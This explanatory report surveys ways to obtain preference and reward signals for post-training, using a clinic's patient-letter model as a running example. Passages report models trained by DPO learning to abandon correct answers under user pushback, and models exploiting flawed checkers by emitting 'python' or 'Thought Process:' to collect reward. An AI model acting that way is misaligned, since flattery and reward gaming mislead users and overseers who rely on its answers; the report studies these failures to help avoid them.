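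The learned criteria nearly matched the human-written ones overall, but scored 83.8% against 92.5% on safety, the category most similar to a dangerous omission in a letter. The method also needs tens of thousands of preference pairs, which nobody has for the clinic's letters. The clinic would do better to write one list of criteria by hand. Thirty hours of doctors' time would cost $4,500. Patients should help with the criteria about tone.

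### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, and that AI preference data is the reverse. A model given the same instructions usually judges similar letters the same way, so an error on one is likely to recur on the others.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but that ten percentage points more noise could lower the trained model's win rate by 30 points. A team can reduce noise by using more raters or dropping doubtful pairs, but collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't reduce that judge's bias and trains the model to reproduce it more thoroughly.

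Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) give examples of such biases in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. They collected choices that working software developers had made between two code completions, two edits or two chat replies. They gave the same pairs to 13 judges, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, models trained specifically to judge, and reward models.

The best judges matched the developers on only 68% of completions, 67% of chat replies and 56% of edits, even after the researchers dropped every verdict that changed when they swapped the order of the answers. Many verdicts changed. If the overall accuracy figures include those as errors, as they seem to, GPT-5 gave a stable verdict on about 83% of chat pairs and one small specialised judge on only 30%. Models trained to judge were not reliably better than general ones.

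To find out what caused the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues had a model score each pair on a list of qualities, such as clarity and error handling. They fitted a statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weight each quality received. Eight qualities had significantly different weights. In chat, the judges favoured longer explanations than the developers did. For completions, the judges gave more weight than the developers to whether the code worked and less to whether it was clear. In one edit, the developer picked the version with more comments and less error handling, and the judge picked the other.

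The developers' choices were noisy too. When other people judged 30 pairs of each kind, their majority agreed with the original developer on 25 completions, 20 edits and 21 chat replies. With so few pairs, people's advantage over the best judges is clear only for completions. The differences in weights are stronger evidence, because random disagreement among developers wouldn't make the judges consistently favour long explanations.

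Using a judge with the same preference would train the clinic's model to write longer letters, whether or not patients wanted them. Adding judges from other companies might not help, because Mittal and colleagues found these differences after pooling results from all the judges.

### Licences and open models

A company that sells access to a model may restrict what customers do with its output. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *Dr. SoW* that these terms generally prevent commercial use of preference labels from proprietary judges. Terms differ and change, and some prohibit only the development of competing models, so the clinic should read its provider's current terms before paying for 5,000 verdicts.

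*Dr. SoW*, short for "density ratio of strong over weak", avoids proprietary judges by comparing two open models from the same family. One has had good preference training and the other has had little or none. The reward for an answer is

reward = log( π_strong(answer) / π_weak(answer) ),

where π is the probability that each model gives to the answer. This is the same kind of ratio that DPO uses. Suppose the strong model gives letter A a log-probability of −200 and the weak model gives it −230, so A's reward is 30. For letter B, the figures are −180 and −195, so B's reward is 15. The strong model is more likely to write B, but A wins because preference training has made it much more probable than it was.

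Xu and colleagues tested 221 pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a verified better answer. The labels were better when the gap in quality between the two models was larger. When the gap was close to zero, the method did little better than guessing. The basic version of the method scored 77.2% with its best-known pair. Adding special instructions to prompts about safety, maths or code raised that to 82.6%, compared with 85.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. The stronger model in the pair scored 50% when the researchers used it as an ordinary judge.

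*Dr. SoW* also used its labels to train Llama 3 8B. The model's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 40.7%, but it reached 55.2% when trained on labels from a good open reward model instead. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the model trained on *Dr. SoW* labels scored higher, at 37.4% against 30.6%. Its answers there were about a third longer, and the scores were not corrected for length, so some of that lead may come from length.

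The method still depends on human preferences, which the strong model normally learned from someone's earlier data. When neither model had preference training, the basic version of the method left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged, at 23.3%. Open models also have their own licences, and some developers trained theirs on the output of proprietary models.

By 2026 the clinic had the simpler option of using a larger open model as an ordinary judge. GPT-OSS-120B did well in Sun and colleagues' tests when it had good criteria. The clinic could run it on its own computers, so patients' notes would never have to leave the building.

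### Choosing which pairs people should judge

AI labels are cheap enough that a team can have a model judge every pair and spend its budget for human labels on selected pairs. The selection methods use different definitions of a hard case, and only some were tested with people.

#### Routing pairs to people or to a model

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the research institute Ai2 for predicting which mixture of human and GPT-4 labels will train the best reward model. The researchers had both crowdworkers and GPT-4 label more than 10,000 pairs of answers. They built many datasets with some labels from people and the rest from GPT-4, trained a reward model on each, and measured its score on RewardBench. They then fitted a simple regression to predict that score from the kinds of pairs people had labeled, using features such as prompt length and the similarity of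 the two answers. This let them compare many mixtures without training a reward model on each one.

The best mixture of human and model labels used human labels for about 37% of the pairs and gave better results than the fully human dataset. Results were similar with three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complicated requirements. Simple prompts may not need a person, and the most complicated ones may be as hard for people as for the model.

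The study's use of real human labels is a strength, but the researchers needed labels for every pair before they could learn which pairs people could skip. A clinic could apply the general finding by sending its moderately complicated cases to doctors, but it couldn't expect the same 63% saving on a new task.

#### Correcting the judge's likely mistakes

*RLTHF* looks for errors in the judge's labels. It works in rounds:

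1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The method sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. Where the reward model strongly disagrees, the label is probably wrong, and the method reverses it automatically.
3. People label the next pairs in the order, where the reward model disagrees weakly or has no clear preference.
4. A new reward model trains on the labels it agreed with most, plus the human labels, which count four times.

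After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ran the rounds on a quarter of the data. On HH-RLHF, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6%, up from GPT-4o's initial 75%, with human labels for 6% of all the pairs. On the Reddit summaries, it reached 88.0%, up from 79%, with human labels for 7%. Using the same number of human labels on random pairs improved accuracy only slightly, and repeating the rounds with no human labels barely improved it.

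They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model by DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each trained model's answers to those of the SFT model.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

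Whenever the method required a human label, the researchers took it from the existing dataset instead of asking a person. Because the datasets contain errors, they had first trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with its scores, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct.

Reversing the labels may well have removed more errors than it added, since DPO on the original labels did worse, at 51.0% and 59.4%. But it also made the "human" labels closer to what a reward model would produce, and *RLTHF* uses a reward model to recover them. Real doctors would be less consistent, so the clinic should expect lower accuracy than reported.

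The small percentages are also shares of large datasets. Six per cent of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs is about 9,700 labels, nearly twice the clinic's whole order of 5,000 pairs. The same share of the clinic's order is 300, and the experiment doesn't show that 300 would be enough.

#### Asking about the most informative pairs

Active selection chooses what to label while the model is training. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for DPO. In each round, the current model generates pairs of answers, and the method computes the model's implied reward for each answer, which is β times the log-ratio in the DPO loss. It then selects the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward for labelling.

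Selecting the pairs on which the model is most certain can save labels, because these include the pairs where it confidently prefers the wrong answer, and DPO learns most from those. On film reviews, 256 labels on selected pairs gave a win rate of 82%, compared with 76% for 256 labels on random pairs and 84% for 512. On Reddit summaries, 384 labels on selected pairs gave 58%, and 512 on random pairs gave 56%. In these tests, selection saved between a quarter and half of the labels.

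GPT-4 supplied all the labels and judged the results for models of about 800 million parameters. The researchers chose it partly for its consistency. It gave the same verdict twice on more than 90% of a sample of 50 pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. Doctors might be less consistent than GPT-4, and a method that looks for surprising labels could then waste effort on their mistakes.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, instead estimate how uncertain the reward model is, using only its last layer, about 512 parameters, to limit computation. Their method then compares the answer that looks best with another that is either also strong or especially uncertain. An even balance between strength and uncertainty worked best, but that result comes from a test on a mathematical function with two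 variables. Their language-model test used existing labels and a model with only 70 million parameters, which is too small for the clinic to learn much from it about letters.

#### Spreading a few labels over many pairs

Galatolo and Beloucif start with about 500 labelled pairs and use them to label 50,000 more. They run each answer through the language model and record the activations (the numbers the model computes internally) from layers just past the middle. They then train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell the activations of chosen answers from those of rejected ones. The probe labels the remaining pairs, and the model trains on them as usual. Fitting the probe takes less than a minute.

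On HH-RLHF, the probe matched 57–62% of the human labels, close to the 63% agreement among raters. Training by DPO on 50,000 spread labels beat training directly on the original 500 for four of five models. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the version trained on spread labels won 47% of comparisons and lost 29%, with the rest tied. The advantage disappeared once direct training used somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels. With 50,000 real labels, direct training by DPO was clearly better.

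The researchers recommend IPO, a variant of DPO that they found more tolerant of wrong labels, but their own results on Nectar and UltraFeedback make this doubtful. With IPO, most of the models trained on spread labels lost heavily to models trained on random labels, which suggests that the training itself went wrong. The evidence for DPO is more consistent, though a 14-billion-parameter model judged nearly all the comparisons. Four people checked 250 pairs of answers and found the same general pattern.

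The probe could help with preferences that judges don't share. In a dataset of choices made by people from many countries, base models' activations separated chosen from rejected answers, but the separation shrank or vanished after ordinary post-training. If the clinic wanted to use a probe to extend its patients' choices, it should try one on a base model as well as on its chat model.

#### What the clinic would pay

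At $25 for one doctor's judgement, the label counts in these tests translate into very different bills.

| Method | Labels in the test | Source of the labels | Same share of the clinic's 5,000 pairs | Same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 37% of about 10,000 | Crowdworkers | $46,250 | About $92,500 |
| Correcting likely mistakes | 6–7% of 93,000–161,000 | Existing human labels, a fifth to a quarter of them reversed | $7,500–8,750 | About $163,000–242,000 |
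| Active selection | Up to 768 | GPT-4 | – | $19,200 |
| Label spreading | 500 | Existing human labels | – | $12,500 |

Label spreading costs the least when used under the conditions in which it was tested, but the clinic would need tens of thousands of unlabelled pairs. If the clinic could afford $62,500 for 2,500 judgements, it would probably do better to train on them directly.

The clinic could also send doctors only the pairs on which its judge changes its verdict when the drafts swap places. If that happened with 17% of pairs, as it apparently did for GPT-5 on chat replies, one doctor could judge all 850 of those pairs for $21,250. None of these studies tested that rule, but it needs no extra training or software.

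Selecting hard cases can miss a judge's consistent biases, though. A judge that always favours longer letters will do so confidently and in both orders, so those pairs won't look hard. *RLTHF* has the same problem, because a reward model trained on the judge's labels will learn the same bias, and its scores will match those labels. In that method people also check some of the pairs that look easy, but these make up fewer than 0.1% of the data, or at most five pairs for the clinic.

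The clinic should therefore also draw 200 pairs at random from those that were easy for the judge. One doctor could check them in 33 hours for $5,000, which would measure the judge's error rate to within about six or seven percentage points. Patients should do the checking for questions of tone.

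## Training signals that need no judge

Using a model as a judge is cheap, but people have to check its judgments for bias. Some training methods need no judge. A rule can determine in advance which of two letters counts as better, a program can compare a letter with the patient's record, or a score can be calculated from the probabilities that a model assigns to text. The clinic could afford any of these methods, so its choice depends on what each would teach the model.

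### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Delta learning builds preference pairs from two models of unequal strength. It always marks the stronger model's answer as chosen and the weaker model's as rejected, so nobody has to compare them. The clinic could have a large open model and a small one from the same family each write a letter from the same notes, label the large model's letter as better, and train on the pairs with DPO.

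The stronger model doesn't have to be better than the model in training. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by training Llama 3.2 3B toward the artificial goal of using more bold section headings. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings was labeled better than one with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels swapped lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in both answers barely changed it.

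The answers with three headings were worse than the model's own by this measure, but the difference between three and two still pointed towards more headings. The jump to 81 shows a risk, because the pairs set no upper limit. If the large model's letters were slightly longer than the small one's, the clinic could end up with very long letters.

Geng and colleagues then tried the method on Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had built preference pairs for 271,000 prompts by having GPT-4o score answers from much larger models, and the scoring cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT version of the model but replaced the pairs with answers from two small models.

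| Preference pairs | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original pairs, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped to improve. When GPT-4o judged the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B, its choices matched the size rule 80.5% of the time. Training on those choices gave an average of 62.9, so paying for a judge brought no overall benefit for these pairs.

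The quality gap between the two answers mattered more. GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5, and results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. But training a model to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model left it worse than before. During that training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when even the rejected answer is much better than the model's own, because DPO then discourages good writing. If so, the clinic has reason not to take its rejected letters from an excellent model.

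They also proved that the idea works for a simple classifier under certain conditions. Each model is represented by an arrow, and a better model's arrow points closer to the correct direction. Suppose two arrows of length 1 extend 0.3 and 0.1 in that direction. Both models are poor, but subtracting the weaker arrow from the stronger leaves 0.2 in the correct direction. The difference also contains both models' errors, but in a problem with many dimensions those errors are usually almost unrelated to the errors of the model being trained. Training can therefore improve that model for a while before it starts to fit the other two models' errors.

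### What else the pairs teach

Ai2 used delta learning for about half of the preference data in Olmo 3, its 2025 family of open models. The DPO stage used 125,000 pairs in which the response from Qwen3-32B was always preferred to the one from Qwen3-0.6B. It also used 125,000 pairs of responses from a pool of 23 models, which GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the DPO stage made Olmo-3-7B more likely to give in to users who were wrong. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook disagreed. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

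Training on only the pairs built by rule raised the rate to 35%, while the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. When the researchers reversed the labels on the rule-built pairs, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. This is the best evidence that the choice of models caused the problem, because the prompts and answers stayed the same.

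Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO teaches a model to favour traits that make an answer more likely to come from the chosen model than from the rejected one, and how readily they gave in was one difference between the two. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on answers from other pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which each pair of teachers gave in accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models did.

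The clinic couldn't have found this problem by reading the data. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly backing down. The chosen answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs ranked most suspicious by a detection method didn't reduce the problem.

The same thing happened with Tülu 3, whose original judged pairs slightly lowered the rate, while rule-built pairs for the same prompts more than doubled it. Judged pairs draw their chosen answers from many models, so no single model's habits dominate. The study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of conversation, but that kind matters to a clinic because a patient may write back insisting that the dose in the letter is wrong. If the model also answers replies, it must not agree just to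 please the patient.

The effect would probably be smaller with 5,000 pairs, since the full effect appeared in Olmo only with at least 75,000. But the tendency to give in and the model's success at learning the preferences grew in much the same way as the data increased, so a dataset too small to cause the problem may also be too small to help much.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied more superficial habits. Suppose the chosen model uses bullet points in a share p of its answers and the rejected model in a share q. Someone who looked only for bullet points could then pick the chosen answer with accuracy

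½ + ½ |p − q|.

Suppose one model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers, another uses them in 30%, and the first model's answer is always labeled as the better one. Picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither has them, then matches the label 80% of the time. A model trained on these pairs can therefore learn to favor bullet points instead of good answers. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the same two models write all of them.

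Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of the pairs that Curci and colleagues generated. In an existing dataset that used many models and a judge, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to maths problems.

Training on such pairs worked badly. The judged dataset raised Olmo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several choices of pair. Drawing answers from nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, worked better than using a single pair for three of four other trained models. This method also used no judge, but it did much worse than the judged data.

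This contradicts Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged data with both Tülu 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2. The two studies trained different models on different prompts and mostly used different pairs of teachers, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict. The clinic can't assume that a pair of teachers that worked for Tülu 3 would work for its letters.

The clinic could apply Lambert's rule by prompting one model with and without its style guide as the constraint, which would avoid the differences between two models' habits. The guide might still change the length or layout of the responses, so the clinic would have to compare those before training. None of these studies tested this version.

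### Checks in place of rankings

A verifiable reward comes from a program that tests the answer. In mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For code, it runs a set of tests. For instructions about format, it can count words, look for a required heading or search for a banned term. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the program gives each a 1 or a 0, and reinforcement learning makes the passing answers more likely. This replaces both the raters and the reward model, although people usually still supply the answer key or write the tests.

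Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe the most common way to turn these scores into training. It compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the clinic's model writes eight letters from the same notes, and six give the right dose. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct letter gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so a wrong letter has three times as much influence as a correct one. If only two letters were right, they would get 1.73 each and the six wrong ones would get −0.58. If all eight were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

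A current model usually copies a dose correctly, so the clinic would often find that nearly every letter passes the check. The check would then provide little training signal, but the clinic can still run it on each finished letter before a doctor signs it.

| Part of the letter | What a program can check | How a bad letter could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | It matches the prescription record | The letter lists several doses, including the right one |
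| Follow-up date | It matches the appointment system | The date is right but the letter names the wrong department |
| Abbreviations | None from a list appears | The letter uses one that isn't on the list |
| Length | The word count is under a limit | The letter leaves out a warning to save space |
| Tone | Nothing reliable | – |

Programs can measure features that seem related to tone, such as sentence length and reading level, but rewarding these would teach the model to write short, simple sentences whether or not they were kind. For example, "The scan found cancer. Call us." would score well on both.

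The checks also make mistakes. A program that looks for "25 mg" would reject a letter that correctly says "half a 50 mg tablet". Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based maths checkers mostly make this kind of mistake. When they accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers in maths and 42–65% in general science. Code tests tend to make the opposite mistake, accepting programs with faults that the tests don't cover. In one study, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the software problems it tried.

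Random mistakes mostly slow training down. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the useful signal shrinks to

1 − a − b

of its full strength. For a dose check that accepts 5% of wrong letters and rejects 10% of correct ones, that is 85%. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% for correct rewards. The formula isn't a guarantee, though. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

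Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In another experiment, the checker for some arithmetic problems also accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

A language model used as the checker can have this kind of flaw too. One accepted "Thought Process:", a typical opening for a piece of reasoning, as a correct answer, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became that phrase.

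The clinic could easily build such a flaw into its dose check. If the program searched the whole letter for the right dose, a letter that listed every common dose would always pass. The program should instead require exactly one dose for each drug, and someone should regularly read a few of the letters that pass during training.

### Labels that predict one another

The clinic has no answer key for tone, but a base model's training data includes many kind letters and many frightening ones, so the model may be able to tell them apart without labeled examples.

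Internal coherence maximization (ICM) tries to use that knowledge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it to label a dataset with no outside answers. For the clinic, each example would be a pair of letters with the claim "A is more reassuring than B", and ICM would label each claim true or false. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

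score = α × mutual predictability − contradictions.

To compute mutual predictability, ICM puts all the labelled examples except one into the model's prompt and records the probability the model gives to the missing label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Suppose there are three pairs of letters, and the gentler letter is labelled better in each. The model might then give each label a probability of 0.8, for a total of −0.67. If the harsher letter is labelled better in one pair, the pattern is less clear, and the probabilities might be 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, for a total of −2.63. ICM would rank the consistent set higher because its total is higher.

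The model could also get a high total by labelling everything "true". The count of contradictions guards against this, because "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The constant α starts at 50, so a single contradiction costs little compared with a change in predictability, and ICM also repairs contradictions directly as it searches:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
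2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely, given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and takes the one with the best score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on. This helps it recover from a bad start.

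Wen and colleagues tested ICM on judging whether solutions to maths problems were correct and whether claims were true. Training on its labels worked as well as training on the right answers. On pairs of chatbot replies, its labels worked better than human ones. But each human training label came from one rater, while the test used the majority view of four, so some of ICM's advantage may come from the noise in single judgements.

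The largest test used data for training Claude 3.5 Haiku. ICM labelled 6,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on those pairs labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. A final reward model was then trained on the full set. This model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on high-quality human labels. An assistant trained with the ICM-based reward model won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-label reward model. Another of Anthropic's reward models judged those comparisons, so they don't show that people would prefer the ICM-based assistant. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had much more training, beat the assistant based on human labels 92% of the time.

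*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation of why training without a judge can work. A method has to choose among many possible sets of labels. Choosing labels that are likely together under a pretrained model favours explanations that are simple given its training data. For common ideas such as truth and helpfulness, this preference is a good guide to the correct labels.

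ICM doesn't help with a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems, where the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. With only the instruction to judge which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing. The clinic may have preferences of this sort. If its patients have complained about letters that explain the test before giving the result, someone has to supply that information, because a base model won't have it.

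ICM also has trouble with long inputs, because many examples have to fit into one prompt. For the short chatbot replies, Wen and colleagues used 160 examples per prompt. If each of the clinic's examples, made up of notes and two letters, came to 1,500 words, 160 of them would come to 240,000 words, well over Llama 3.1's limit of 128,000 tokens. The clinic could leave out the notes and compare only the letters, which might be enough for tone but not accuracy.

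A bigger concern is that ICM might find a coherent pattern that isn't the one the clinic wants. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods on this problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their results apply to ICM only indirectly, because they used a substitute that needs less compute and that earlier work had found to be about as accurate.

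One test added a remark that someone agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. This made most methods more than ten percentage points less accurate at identifying the correct solution. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were true, but the labels from nearly all the methods matched the speakers' political leanings better than the facts. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no right answer, as on maths.

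For the clinic, the more noticeable pattern might be length or formality. The labels would look orderly and the score would be high, so the clinic couldn't detect the mistake from the method alone. It would still need patients to check a sample of the labels.

### How predictable a letter is to another model

Cross-model entropy avoids labels by asking how surprising one model's answer is to another. A second model, the verifier, reads the prompt and the answer and gives each token a probability. The surprise at a token is

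−log P(token, given the prompt and everything before it),

and the reward is higher when the surprise is lower. Suppose the notes say that a patient takes a tablet twice a day. The verifier might give "twice" a probability of 0.9 at that point in the letter and "once" a probability of 0.02. The surprise is 0.1 for "twice" and 3.9 for "once", so training discourages the error at the exact word where it occurs.

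Gorbett and Shirazi compared each token's reward with the rewards of tokens at the same position in other answers to the same prompt. They trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters from four families, using a larger Gemma model as the verifier. In comparisons scored by two AI judges, the trained models had win rates of 52.5–71.4% against the same models before this training, counting ties as half a win.

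The claim that training with cross-model entropy matched DPO for one Olmo model rests on weak evidence. The resulting model won only 44% of direct comparisons with the DPO version, up from about 41% for the SFT model it started from. The result looks better in comparisons with a third model, which the two versions beat 36% and 38% of the time.

A control experiment supports the basic idea. A Qwen model trained with a verifier whose weights were random won 56% of comparisons with its starting version, compared with 59% to 70% when trained with real verifiers. Larger verifiers generally worked better, and a verifier from another model family worked better than one from the same family.

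A predictable letter isn't always a good one, though. "I know you were hoping to be well enough for your daughter's wedding" is kind because it is particular to one patient, which also makes it surprising. Training against surprise could make letters both more accurate and more generic. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that answers could drift towards the verifier's style. They didn't see this happen, but they didn't test long training runs or have people judge the answers.

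### Why self-training can collapse

The risk is greater when the reward comes from the model's own answers, as in majority voting, where the most common answer counts as correct. He et al. found that such training eventually collapses and explained why it makes the answers a model already tends to give even more likely.

If the most common answer has probability p, a full round of optimisation multiplies its odds, p / (1 − p), by exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. Real training moves in the same direction but more slowly. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

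Researchers trained a model on each of 25 maths problems separately, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, and in the other three it changed whether the answer was right. Larger training sets eventually led to collapse in nearly every setting they tried, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

Voting doesn't suit whole letters, and rewarding a model's confidence in a letter can also fail. When He and colleagues rewarded the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding average confidence instead made the model repeat itself, because repeated words are easy to predict.

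Training on wrong votes often improves models, which is surprising if training only strengthens the answers a model already favors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by the way training adds up the changes suggested by all the questions in a batch. If the errors on different questions push in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions. The correct answers push in a shared direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. With 256 questions, the sum of the errors grows 16-fold and the shared part grows 256-fold.

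In their tests on five models, training on majority votes was expected to change the model in the same direction as training on correct answers, within the margin of error. Reversing a random 30% of the correct labels didn't alter that direction, but reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length did. This matters for letters because a preference for long or formal ones would affect every patient's letter in the same way and wouldn't average out. Even in maths, training on correct answers produced a better model in the end.

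These findings are compatible with the collapses because Wilson and colleagues compared individual updates, and small shared errors can build up over a long run. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) models this buildup. Because all the problems share the same parameters, a small push in a direction common to many of them can reinforce itself until the model gives the same answer to everything. In a small language model, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

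The theory also fits the effect of dataset size. He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 or fewer maths problems, but consistently saw one with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved results on other tests even when nearly all the initial votes were wrong. If the same limits apply to letters, the clinic's 5,000 sets of notes would be well above the safe range.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that training became stable when the researchers left out the questions with wrong majority votes. But they needed the correct answers to know which votes were wrong. A team without those answers can't do this, and it can't rely on the training score to detect failure either. In He and colleagues' runs, the reward from the model's own votes kept rising while its accuracy fell. To know when to stop training, the clinic would need some cases that people had already judged.

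## Where human judgement sits in the pipelines of released models

The clinic now has several substitutes for its doctors' rankings and must decide which to use and in what order. Companies that train large models have faced the same choice, and a few have published what they did at each stage.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta built Llama 2 around human rankings. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team set aside millions of third-party demonstrations because many were poor or too similar to one another, and paid vendors for better ones, stopping at 27,540. When staff compared 180 of the human-written answers with the trained model's, the model's were often just as good. Meta concluded that it was better to spend money on rankings than on more written answers.

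Meta's raters then made 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. A rater wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and marked how much better it was. Meta collected the comparisons weekly and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new version, it collected comparisons of the latest model's answers to keep the data on-policy.

Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the rater's choice on 81% of pairs where the rater had called one answer "significantly better". Where the rater had called the difference negligible or was unsure, it matched 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the clinic ever pays doctors to rank drafts, it should first discard pairs that are nearly the same.

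Meta also did more with its rankings than run one round of reinforcement learning. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the model on those picks. It trained the smaller models on them too, so it could use one set of rankings for the whole family. However, the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, apparently because it had learned only from the second version's answers. Meta fixed this by adding back the best answers from earlier versions.

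Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 in six rounds and collected new human preferences in each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an extra step in which raters could improve the answer they preferred. The edited answer then ranked above the two originals, which gave three preference pairs instead of one. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, presumably because older ones compared answers from weaker models.

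By then, models were writing most of the demonstrations, and the people who had written answers for Llama 2 were mostly choosing between answers and correcting them.

### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of post-training for Ai2's model, none of which uses human rankings.

The Think version, which reasons at length before answering, was first trained with SFT on about 2.3 million examples. People wrote many of the prompts, including some from real conversations with chatbots, but other models wrote the answers. The team filtered out incomplete reasoning, code that failed its tests and answers that didn't follow the prompt's instructions.

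The second stage was DPO on 200,000 pairs built by delta learning, which always prefers the stronger model's answer. The team chose this method because more SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers made Olmo worse, but the same answers were useful when each was paired with a much worse one. Having a judge choose among many models' answers was less attractive because few models with published reasoning were available.

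Collecting 200,000 preference pairs from people would have cost between $200,000 and $2 million, at the $1 to $10 that Lambert gives for each human preference. By comparison, all post-training for the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 chips. That comes to at most $442,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume.

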